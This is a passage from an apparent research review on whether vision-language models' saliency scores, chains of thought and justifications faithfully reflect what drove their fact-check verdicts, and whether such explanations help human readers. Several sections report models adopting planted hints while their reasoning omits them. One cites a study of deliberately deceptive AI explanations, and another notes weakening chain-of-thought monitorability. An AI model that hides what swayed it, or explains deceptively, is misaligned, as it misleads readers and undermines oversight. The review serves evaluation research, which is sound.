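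Suppose a model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.40 with the photo and caption both hidden, 0.48 with only the photo, 0.78 with only the caption, and 0.90 with both. The photo adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.12 if it comes after the caption, an average of 0.10. The caption adds 0.38 if it comes first and 0.42 if it comes after the photo, an average of 0.40. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the total rise of 0.50.

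With more players, the calculation averages over every order in which they could arrive. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, use a formula equivalent to this one, which gives the value for player $i$ among $N$ players:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(B_\pi \text{ with } i) - v(B_\pi)\big]$$

Here, $\pi$ runs through all $N!$ orders of the players, $B_\pi$ is the group of players before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the result when only the given group is present minus the result with no players.

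Parcalabescu and Frank use Shapley values in a measure called MM-SHAP, which calculates each modality's share of the total. They split the text into tokens and the image into patches, estimate a Shapley value for each piece, and add up the values without their signs. The text's share is

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

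and the image has the remainder. In the example above, treating the photo and caption as one piece each, the caption's share is 0.40/0.50, or 80%. If the justification is entirely about the photo, that is a reason to look further. Ignoring the signs prevents two strong effects from cancelling out, for example if the water pushes the model towards "refuted" and the sign pushes it away.

MM-SHAP can be calculated for the justification as well as the verdict, by averaging over the tokens the model writes. But two similar shares can hide very different reasons. Take the model that refutes every flood photo, with these made-up contributions:

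| Part of the post | Contribution to the verdict | Contribution to the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Water in the photo | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Shop sign in the photo | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| "City A" | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| "this week" | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The verdict was based mostly on the water and the justification mostly on the sign. MM-SHAP gives little indication of this mismatch because it measures only the photo's overall share, which is 75% for the verdict and 60% for the justification.

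CC-SHAP, a measure Parcalabescu and Frank proposed as an alternative to editing tests, compares the two columns piece by piece. Its value is 1 if the contributions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity of these columns is about 0.25, a much clearer sign of a mismatch.

A low score still doesn't prove that a justification is unfaithful. Writing a sentence about a sign naturally draws on the sign more than choosing a label does, and Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that they can't say exactly how large each contribution should be.

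### The early findings and a reason to doubt them

In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank applied both measures to four open VLMs with 7 billion parameters each. When the models answered general questions about photos, the text's share was between 85% and 97%. When they explained their answers, it fell by 1 to 30 percentage points. CC-SHAP was mostly negative for three of the models on multiple-choice questions and positive for the newest, mPLUG-Owl3. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why models that hardly use the image to answer would use it more to explain an answer they have already given.

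These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from October 2023 to August 2024, and the tests needed so much computing that the researchers used only 100 examples per dataset. The newer models that Javadov and colleagues tested seem to rely on text and images more evenly. When they classified films by genre, the plot summary alone led to the same answer as the summary and poster together for 45.1% of items, and the poster alone did so for 36.5%. This is only weak evidence that reliance on text has declined, because both the measure and the task were different.

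The result also depends on what MM-SHAP counts as text. This includes the instructions and answer options, and a model can hardly answer without them. In a fact-checker, it also includes the retrieved pages. If a system refutes the flood post because the photo appeared on a 2019 news page, MM-SHAP will attribute the verdict to the text, even though the system used that page as evidence about the photo.

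*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious doubt about MM-SHAP. It tested the measure on a classifier trained to name a digit in an image and ignore an unrelated number in the accompanying text, so the classifier's answers were designed to depend on the image. But MM-SHAP gave the text an average share of 55.0% and ranked the image first for only 28% of inputs. On a second classifier that had to use the text, it ranked the text first for 97%. The digits were artificial, but the results suggest that some of the reliance on text found in earlier work came from the measure itself.

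Both measures take a lot of computation. An exact calculation requires running the model once for every possible group of input pieces, and 30 pieces make more than a billion groups. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used 1,500 runs per item to get a stable estimate, which took 23 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model. They then trained a small network to predict the values, which cut this to two VLM runs and 0.13 seconds. However, the network needs access to the VLM's internal activations. MM-SHAP and CC-SHAP require the model's output probabilities and a way to hide individual pieces of the input, so open models are the practical choice.

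### Later measures

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues object that MM-SHAP doesn't account for the direction of each input's influence. Their own score measures whether each piece of the input moves the model towards the answer it would give without the image. The score is high when the text moves the model towards that answer and the image doesn't move it away.

They tested nine VLMs on images that contradict common sense, such as bananas that aren't yellow. Among the tenth of answers with the lowest scores, 96% were correct, compared with 15% in the highest tenth. The contrast is this sharp partly because the test pairs images with statements for which common sense gives the wrong answer. On two sets of ordinary photos, the score was much worse at predicting one model's mistakes. A wrong answer scored higher than a right one 63% of the time on one set and 64% on the other, where guessing would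 give 50%.

A high score isn't always a fault, either. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour people associate with stop signs, which a model should answer from the text. A model should also rely on the text to judge a caption stating that the dam operator opened the gates on purpose, since the flood photo can't show whether that's true.

Counterfactual modality attribution, which Hasić and colleagues developed, compares the original input with an edited version instead of hiding pieces. Software searches for small changes to the image, the text or both that make the classifier choose another label. The classifier then scores all four combinations of original and edited inputs. If $v(I)$ is its score for the original label with the original image and edited text, $v(T)$ the reverse, $v(IT)$ the score with both originals and $v(\emptyset)$ the score with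 both edited versions, then

$$\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\emptyset), \qquad \Phi_T = v(T) - v(\emptyset)$$

$$\Phi_{IT} = v(IT) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\emptyset)$$

The first two terms are the separate effects of the image and the text, and the third is the effect they have only in combination. On the digit classifiers, the method identified the right input in every case. It needs only the scores for the possible labels, and Hasić and colleagues also ran it on a commercial model through its public interface. Each input took 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor, which is acceptable for an audit but slow for live use.

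The flood post would be harder than the digits because it is false because its photo and caption don't match, and changing either can fix that. Suppose the search changes the caption to "City B, 2019" and leaves the photo alone. The original and edited photos are then identical, so $\Phi_I$ and $\Phi_{IT}$ are both zero and the text gets all the credit. If the search instead changes the photo to show this week's flood in city A and leaves the caption alone, the image gets all the credit, even though the model is the same.

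Hasić and colleagues average over several edits and warn that the result depends on which edits the search finds. For out-of-context images, it would be safer to choose image edits and text edits deliberately and report their results separately. A model that compares the photo with the caption should stop refuting the post after either edit, while the model that treats "this week" as a sign that a post is false would change its verdict only when those words changed.

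## Do step-by-step reasons report what the model saw and what swayed it?

Many VLMs now write their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the flood post, the model might read the shop sign, find the shop's address in the retrieved pages, compare the city with the caption, and then give the verdict "refuted". A chain of thought looks like a better record than a justification written afterwards, because the sentence about the sign could have changed the verdict.

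A model's written reasoning may not be what swayed it, because the model may settle on its answer before it has written much. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested 18 VLMs by cutting the reasoning short at each step and asking for an answer. The models often favoured their final answer from the start or within the first few steps, and later steps mostly strengthened that choice, whether it was right or wrong. On maths problems with diagrams, models trained specifically to reason grew steadily more accurate as they got more of their own reasoning. The accuracy of models trained only to follow instructions hardly changed, so much of what they wrote was probably a justification added afterwards. Monitors that oversee AI systems often read this kind of reasoning along with the systems' actions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026),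 several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Planting a hint

A researcher can test whether the written reasoning includes a known influence on the answer:

1. The model answers a question, and the researcher keeps the questions it gets right.
2. The researcher adds a hint that favours a wrong answer, leaving the question and the evidence alone.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

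The planted-hint test goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers could change a text-only language model's choice without appearing in its reasoning. Other tests edit the visual details a model cites or remove its whole image or text, which are inputs it was meant to use. With a planted hint, the researcher adds something the model was not meant to use and knows in advance what a full account should mention.

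A model can also pick the hinted answer by chance. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues allow for this by running each question ten times with the hint and ten times without it. If $Y=1$ means that the model gives the hinted answer and $X$ records whether the hint is present, the total effect is

$$TE = \Pr(Y=1 \mid X=1) - \Pr(Y=1 \mid X=0)$$

Suppose a system checks the flood photo with its accurate caption, "City B, 2019", and wrongly refutes the post in one run out of ten. A researcher then adds the sentence "Fact-checkers have rated this photo false" to the retrieved text, and the system refutes the post in seven runs out of ten. The total effect is 0.6, so the added sentence probably accounts for about six of the seven wrong verdicts. If the reasoning in all seven runs discusses only the waterline, then in most of those runs it leaves out what changed the verdict.

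### Hints in words and hints in pictures

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, planted hints in text and images. They used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera, with the objects outlined in colored boxes, such as a pillow in red and a desk in blue. In the text, they suggested an answer outright, put asterisks around one option, or swapped the order of the options. In the image, they wrote a suggested answer across the photo, thickened one box, or switched the objects' left and right positions.

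In one version of each question, the hint favoured the correct answer, and in the other it favoured the wrong one. When a model's answer followed the hint, GPT-4.1 classified its reasoning as openly relying on the hint, mentioning but discarding it, or not mentioning it. Balasubramanian and colleagues counted only the first kind as faithful.

Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, reported relying on hints much more often than the other models, whose rate was effectively zero. But even the reasoning models mentioned image hints less often than text hints, and subtle hints less often than explicit ones. They almost never mentioned the thickened box or the left-right position, although these had changed their answers.

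The same study looked at two misleading patterns that nobody had planted. Models had to classify birds as water birds or land birds when the background sometimes suggested the wrong type, and say whether a celebrity was blond in a collection where most of the blond people are women. Across twelve models, the reasoning cited the background 41% to 94% of the time. It cited gender as a reason for the hair colour 0% of the time for eleven models and 1% for the other, although many models mentioned the person's gender.

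Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models report the cues that seem reasonable to use. A bird's surroundings are a sensible clue to its type, while a person's gender is a poor clue to their hair colour. This explanation fits the results, but the models may also have mentioned gender less often because they relied on it less. A misleading background lowered accuracy by 7 to 64 percentage points, while a misleading gender lowered it by 2 to 10 points for eleven of the models and not at all for the other.

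It is also unclear how much it matters that the hint is in the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues moved written hints from the prompt into the picture and found that most of them affected answers about as much as before, and that this effect was about as easy to detect. Text is still readable inside a picture, whereas a thicker box is easy to overlook or hard to defend as a reason. How subtle a hint is may therefore matter more than whether it appears in the prompt or the image.

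Reasoning that never mentions a hint can still show signs of the hint's influence. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that such abrupt reversals were more common when the hint favoured the wrong answer, so a reader could treat them as a warning. But they were less common with image hints, which models were also least likely to mention.

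### Admitting a hint and resisting it

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that mention a hint are less likely to choose the wrong answer it favours. For the same images, it measured targeted errors, in which the model chose that wrong answer, and cue acknowledgment, in which the model's reasons explicitly mentioned the hint. A mention counted even if the model rejected the hint, but merely repeating the hinted answer did not.

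The main experiment used Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, and computer-generated scenes of coloured polygons. In one scene, the model correctly identified an eight-sided polygon as purple, but when the image contained marks favouring "red", it answered "red" and didn't mention the marks. A text hint had the same effect.

The researchers took the 50 scenes that the model had got right without hints. They compared its answers when only the image contained a misleading hint with its answers when a text hint favoured the same wrong option:

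| Outcome | Image hint only | Image and text hints |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted answer and mentioned a hint | 4 | 43 |
| Chose the hinted answer and mentioned no hint | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted and mentioned a hint | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted and mentioned no hint | 3 | 1 |

Targeted errors rose from 44 to 49 of the 50 scenes, or from 88% to 98%. Errors with no mention of a hint fell from 40 to 6, or from 80% to 12%. Someone who counted only these silent errors would conclude that the model had improved greatly, when it had in fact become slightly worse. The two measures are related by

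$$\text{silent error rate} = \text{targeted error rate} \times (1 - a)$$

where $a$ is the share of targeted errors that come with a mention of a hint. With both hints, this is 0.98 × (1 − 43/49) = 0.12. The silent error rate can fall because the model makes fewer errors or because it mentions the hint in more of them, and here only the second happened.

A mention of one hint can also hide the omission of another. Of the 49 explanations for targeted errors when both hints were present, 35 named only the text hint, 3 named only the image hint, 5 named both, and 6 named neither. The model mentioned the image hint in 7 of its 50 responses when it was the only hint and in 8 when there were two, so nearly all the additional mentions were of the text hint. These counts don't show whether the model failed to detect the marks or detected them and left them out.

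The large fall in silent errors is hard to attribute to chance. The rise in targeted errors is less certain because it comes from a net change of only five scenes, and its confidence interval includes zero after correcting for all the study's comparisons. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also chose this comparison as their main one after the fact. An LLM judge labeled the mentions, and its labels matched the final human labels in 112 of 113 checks.

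The pattern varied between models. The next table gives the number of errors with the image hint alone, then with both hints. The photos are recoloured pictures from COCO, a widely used image collection.

| Images and model | Cases | Targeted errors | Errors with no hint mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5 | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5 | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
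| Polygons, Gemma 3 | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| Photos, Qwen2.5-VL | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| Photos, Qwen3.5 | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| Photos, InternVL3.5 | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| Photos, Gemma 3 | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

Targeted errors rose in every row, while silent errors fell only for three models on polygons. Qwen3.5's polygon results are the clearest reason to report the two measures separately. With both hints present, all 48 responses mentioned at least one, and half gave the hinted answer, so a mention did not help predict whether a response would give that answer.

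These open models have only 4 to 9 billion parameters, but small tests of commercial models also gave mixed results. When asked to compare pictures by art style or visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna switched to the hinted answer in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned a hint. It did not switch in any of the 48 cases with recoloured photos. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite switched on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a hint every time. The tests used different procedures, so their results can't be used to rank the companies' models.

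Asking the model to be more open did not reliably reduce its errors. When the prompt told Qwen2.5-VL to list its visual evidence and name any hints, its silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from six to none, but it still chose the hinted answer in 39. On 65 photos, targeted errors rose from 83.1% to 95.4% with the same instruction. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tried a text hint attributed to an earlier annotator, with a warning that it might be wrong. On 49 scenes, silent errors fell from 39 to 5, while targeted errors stayed at 43.

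The researchers also tested whether better reasoning would correct the model's answer. For 50 photos with misleading hints, they gave Qwen2.5-VL the reasoning it had written for the same photo without hints, and it chose correctly 30 times. When they gave it only the answer from the hint-free run, it chose correctly 38 times. When they gave it the reasoning without the parts that identified the answer, it chose correctly once. The 30 correct choices therefore don't show that the reasoning itself helped, since the answer alone had a similar effect. The experiment also doesn't show that detailed visual reasoning is useless, because most of what remained after the removal was generic.

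### Catching a hint that the reader doesn't know about

Researchers who plant a hint know what to look for, but readers of a fact-check usually don't. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues compared the two situations using maths problems contained entirely in an image. They added a misleading text hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer was B, and had another VLM read the reasoning. In one version of the task, they told this VLM that there might have been a hint and asked whether a hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, they didn't mention hints and asked whether the reasoning relied mainly on the text or the image.

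The reasoning-trained models mentioned the hints more often, so a reading model did well when checking for hints. But when it only had to choose between text and image, it often mistook their long, fluent reasoning for a real analysis of the diagram. The instruction-tuned models mentioned the hints less, but their shorter reasoning contradicted the image in ways that revealed the hints' influence. A spot check with a stronger reading model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave similar scores on the text-or-image question.

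In a fact-check, a longer and more detailed chain of thought can make it harder to notice that a caption determined the model's verdict.

### Checking the statements about the image

Another approach is to check whether the reasoning describes the image correctly. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) splits reasoning into perception steps, which describe something in the image, and inference steps, which draw conclusions from it. "The sign has the name of a bakery on it" is a perception step, and "The bakery is in city B, so the caption is false" is an inference step. Only perception steps can be checked against the photo alone.

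A VLM judge first describes the image, then labels each step and decides whether the image supports each perception step. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of perception steps that the image does not support. The researchers annotated 300 responses themselves to test the judges. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had a correlation of 0.93 with their counts of perception steps and 0.69 with their counts of false ones.

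Uppaal and colleagues also tried to repair the false steps. A second model finds the first false step, the VLM rewrites it in up to three attempts, and the reasoning continues from there. The table shows results for ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, before and after this repair.

| Benchmark | False perception steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
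| MMEvalPro (perception questions) | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which finds the false steps, is closely related to the judge, so part of the fall may reflect their similar judgments. Accuracy also rose, which suggests that at least some repairs were real. But accurate descriptions are only loosely related to correct answers. Before the repair, the model being tested made the fewest false statements on MMVP, where it also got the fewest answers right.

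Uppaal and colleagues call this property visual faithfulness, but it is closer to evidence support, with the image as the evidence. They note that a model can go straight from its internal representation of the image to an answer and generate the reasoning as a justification. The model that refutes every flood photo could read the shop sign correctly and pass every perception check. The repair could even hide a problem. If it replaces a false statement about the sign with a true one and the verdict stays the same, the text becomes more convincing but no more accurate about how the model reached the verdict.

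*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a spot-the-difference task to make guessing from language harder. It has 3,000 pairs of photos that differ by one to five edits, each of which recolours, removes or moves an object. For pairs with several edits, the model first counts the differences. The next prompt presents that count as fact and instructs the model to find them. The reasoning score is the fraction of the model's described differences that are real.

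Of the 12 models, GLM-4.5V scored highest on both detection (92.5 out of 100) and reasoning (58.3). Lv and colleagues call this gap "seeing but lying", which is a stronger claim than the scores support. A model can score well on detection without identifying what changed. On a separate measure of whether it named the right kinds of object, GLM-4.5V scored 69.6, so it had probably missed many of the changes. The second prompt also forces a model that has overcounted to either invent a difference or contradict the user. A false description could come from poor vision, a bad guess or a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer.

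Similar doubts apply to a consistency test in the same benchmark. Lv and colleagues asked models separately whether two photos were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL 7B contradicted itself less often on the hard pairs (12.2%) than on the easy ones (23.0%), mainly because it missed more of the small differences and consistently called the photos identical. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) identifies the general problem that a benchmark can't separate task difficulty from the faithfulness of the reasoning when every question has a correct answer.

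### Hints that a fact-checker would meet

None of these studies tested fact-checks, but image-text claims contain many natural equivalents of a planted hint. A researcher could add any of these to the flood post:

| Hint | Verdict it favours | When it would be real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A news channel's logo in the corner of the photo, captioned "City A this week" | Supported | The channel did publish the photo as showing this week's flood |
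| A watermark naming a photographer in city A | Supported | The photographer's archive contains the photo, with a matching date and place |
| "Confirmed: this is City A this week" instead of the plain caption | Supported | Never, because a confident tone adds no evidence |
| A sentence in the retrieved text that fact-checkers rated the photo false, when the caption is the accurate "City B, 2019" | Refuted | The fact-check exists and covers this caption |

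The last column is the main difference from the polygon scenes, where a hint was never a good reason for an answer. A fact-checker is supposed to consider who published a photo and what others have found out about it. The researcher therefore has to plant hints known to be false and keep enough other evidence to reach the correct verdict. If the system follows the hint anyway, it has failed to resist it. If its reasoning also leaves the hint out, that is a separate failure, and would be even if the hint were true.

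Based on the experiments so far, a system would probably mention a verdict quoted in the retrieved text more often than a logo in the corner of the photo. Its reasoning might then discuss the verdict but not mention the logo, even though the logo also influenced the result, so a researcher who plants both should record each one separately.

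## Do written justifications help readers and fact-checkers?

Even a faithful, well-supported justification for the flood post may not help anyone decide whether to share the photo. Researchers can find out only by showing people the justification and watching what they do.

### What a reader study can measure

Someone who reads the two sentences about the 2019 date and the shop sign may like them, trust the system more, judge the post correctly, or learn to predict how the system would label the next flood photo. The most demanding outcome is that they accept the system's verdicts when these are right and reject them when they are wrong. Researchers call accepting a wrong output overreliance.

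Whether readers like a justification is the easiest thing to measure. In *CMIE* (2025), which describes a system for out-of-context images, raters saw an image, a caption, a true-or-false label and the model's justification for the label. They scored the justification from 1 to 5, giving higher scores to those they found thorough and convincing. The raters didn't have to use the justifications to decide anything, so the scores measure plausibility, and a confident justification based on the wrong detail in the image could have earned a 5.

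*QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) measured how well people could predict a system's verdict. The system, a text-only fact-checker, compares phrases in a claim with phrases in the evidence, one pair at a time, and a fixed rule turns the results into a verdict. Six people who saw only these comparisons guessed the verdict correctly 90% of the time, against 76.9% for an older system called ProoFVer, so they could evidently follow the comparisons. But they did not have to predict the verdict on a new claim, which they would need to do to know when to rely on the system.

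The same people rated ProoFVer's comparisons 4.16 out of 5 for plausibility. Annotators who checked the comparisons for the same 20 claims one by one found only 63.4% correct. Apparently, an explanation can seem quite plausible even when more than a third of its steps are wrong.

### Ten readers and twenty false captions

Qi and colleagues tested their SNIFFER system's explanations of image-text claims on ten readers. The readers judged whether each of 20 captioned news photos was real or fake and gave their confidence, then judged again after reading SNIFFER's verdict and explanation. At first, they correctly called 69% of the items fake. After they read SNIFFER's output, 87% of the initially wrong judgments changed to "fake", and their confidence rose for 42% of the items they had already got right.

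Qi and colleagues rightly take this as evidence of strong persuasive power, but it is much weaker evidence of usefulness because all 20 items were fake. Anything that pushed people towards answering "fake" made them more accurate, and someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 100%. Qi and colleagues also note that people call news fake more readily in an annotation task than when they read social media.

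Participants saw the verdict and the explanation together, so the study can't separate their effects. A bare "No, the image is wrongly used" might have changed just as many minds. The 87% is also about what we would expect if participants had copied SNIFFER's verdict, because the system catches about the same share of false pairs on its full test set. Qi and colleagues don't say whether the sample included any of SNIFFER's mistakes, so the match may be a coincidence.

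A sample with genuine pairs would have been more informative, because SNIFFER wrongly rejects some of them and may then explain the rejection by naming a mismatch that doesn't exist. If 87% of readers gave up a correct judgment after reading such explanations, their persuasiveness would be a serious fault.

A short search found no larger study in which readers judged image-text claims with written justifications, though one may exist. The 2018 experiment that combined highlights with sentences used images, but its participants already knew the correct answers. Better evidence on usefulness comes from studies that used only text.

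### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight text claims each from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a true-or-false verdict from Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and its certainty as a percentage. They could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Half the verdicts were wrong, and certainty was high for some wrong verdicts and low for some right ones.

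One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model correctly judged it false, with 31% certainty. What participants saw next depended on their group:

- **Verdict explanation.** The first group read why the claim was false: a meme had cut short a quotation that went on to say that a windmill on a good site could pay back its energy in three years or less.
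- **Uncertainty explanation.** The second group read which phrases in the evidence agreed or conflicted with the claim, and so raised or lowered the model's certainty.
- **No explanation.** The third group got only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

Participants had up to five minutes per claim to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
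|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Accepted the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 36.6 | 39.3 | 37.3 |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Average helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people accepted the verdict (p = 0.16). Each person saw four wrong verdicts, so the gap between 39.5% and 35.5% is 109 acceptances versus 98, out of 276 in each group. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a rise of a few percentage points, so it doesn't prove that verdict explanations are harmless.

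The difference between the first two rows shows how well participants told right verdicts from wrong ones, and it barely varied. Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the restated verdict, but neither kind made them measurably better at judging when to rely on the system.

The figures for opened evidence probably give the share of people who opened both documents for all eight claims, because they average about 65% and Warren and colleagues report that 64% of all participants did this. But the sentence that introduces these figures mentions the proportion of documents opened, which would be a different measure. Either way, people with an explanation opened less of the evidence. Only three of the 208 people never opened any. In an earlier question-answering study that Warren and colleagues cite, sources were links to outside pages, and people clicked on at least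 one only 22% to 28% of the time.

Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. Some compared it with the explanation and found what one called "errors in the AI's logic". People who trusted the system more tended to follow it more (a correlation of 0.425) and to use the evidence less (−0.29). The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and following the system within each of the three groups, which are hard to reconcile with the positive overall figure. These average −0.29, the same as the overall figure for evidence use, so they may actually be correlations between trust and evidence use.

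The choice participants made was unusual because "do more research" is not the same as rejecting a verdict, and they lost nothing by choosing it. In an early version, Warren and colleagues asked people whether the claim was true and set no time limit. The people they observed often read the evidence and ignored the system, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit. The final experiment is therefore better evidence of how people judge a system than of how they judge a claim.

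Some of the results may not carry over to images. To check the flood post, a reader has to look at the photo on the 2019 page, decide that it is the same photo, and trust the page's date. Comparing two copies of a photo may be easier than reading two documents, but matching a blurred shop sign with a business listing may be much harder. Readers may also treat a dramatic photo as evidence in itself, which they rarely do with a written claim.

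Warren and colleagues also hid the sources' names and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. For an out-of-context image, most of the evidence is who published the photo and when. Participants still tried to guess how reliable the documents were, and some trusted those with statistics more, even though they did not know where the numbers came from.

### Convincing and wrong

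Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found much more overreliance. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. Some participants saw only the claims, while others also got ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation from GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, or both. A fifth group got two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. Nobody had a time limit.

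The table shows the share of correct judgments, with claims split by whether GPT-3.5's single verdict was right. The same split applies to the groups that never saw that verdict.

| What participants saw | Claims GPT-3.5 got right | Claims GPT-3.5 got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
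| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, people were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the paragraphs (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. They spent about the same time on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably didn't notice the difference.

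Whether such explanations help overall depends on how often the system is right. Compared with the paragraphs, an explanation gained readers 8 percentage points when it was right and cost them 19 when it was wrong. If the system is right on a share $p$ of claims, the net gain in points is

$$8p - 19(1-p)$$

which is zero when $p$ is about 0.70. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims, for a gain of about 2 points. A system that was right half the time would cost readers 5.5 points, and one that was right 95% of the time would gain them 6.7. This assumes that readers behave the same way whatever the system's accuracy, when they may well check a better system less.

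Among people who judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation from GPT-3.5, 40.7% had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 answered "false" to the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave facts that confirmed the claim. Current models are less likely to contradict themselves so obviously, so their readers may have fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

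Showing explanations for both sides reduced overreliance but also reduced the benefit of correct explanations. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He ranked fifth, but the explanation supporting the claim just repeated that he was third, and some participants believed it. The method might work better on the flood post if the model doesn't invent facts. The explanation defending the caption could cite this week's flooding in city A, but it would have no earlier source placing this photo there.

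*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also came out in favour of giving both sides. With 25 people per condition, it tested explanations on eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgment. It measured

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

False trust was lowest when people read about both an answer's merits and its faults, and very high when they read only about its merits. By the same measure, the groups in Warren and colleagues' experiment scored 34% with verdict explanations, 31% with uncertainty explanations and 33% with no explanations. The measure can't be used to compare studies with different shares of wrong answers, because someone who accepted everything would score 50% in both of these studies but only 22% with GPT-3.5's verdicts.

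In a March 2026 experiment, Irons, Cooper and colleagues compared three ways of helping people check an AI's work. The 162 participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place. The researchers had made 30% of the details wrong. One group got the full article, another got its three most relevant paragraphs, and a third got a language model's explanation but no article.

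| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but the group with explanations was significantly worse at spotting wrong answers. We can work out roughly how much worse. If $a$ is the share of answers accepted and $c$ the share judged correctly, then the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

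$$w = \frac{a - c + 0.3}{0.6}$$

This gives about 26% with the full article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. The group given the explanation also accepted nearly all the right answers, so its overall accuracy hardly fell.

The instructions to the model explain part of this. Irons and colleagues told it to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so people didn't realise that the explanations usually just defended the answer. The AVerImaTeC baseline similarly explains a verdict it has already chosen.

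Explanations did the most harm when an answer drew on several parts of the article, such as the main finding, and little or no harm when it was a single fact, such as a location. The date of the flood photo is a single fact. The justification for the Kamala Harris photo combined several answers, so it is closer to the first case.

Explanations can also be written to mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people judged news headlines or trivia with AI feedback that was either a bare "This is false" or "This is false because…". Deceptive explanations convinced people more than honest ones and could strengthen their belief in misinformation. The study tested deliberate deception, and an honest system's mistakes may be less persuasive.

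### Why the results differ

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) describes earlier findings on how explanations affect human decisions as inconsistent. The three experiments with the most detailed results also seem to conflict, but they made different comparisons.

| Study | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted with an explanation | Same, in the comparison group | What the comparison group saw |
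|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 22% | 65% | 46% | Paragraphs but no verdict |
| Irons and colleagues | 30% | About 60% | About 19% | The AI's answer and paragraphs |
| Warren and colleagues | 50% | 39.5% or 32.1% | 35.5% | The verdict, its certainty and the evidence |

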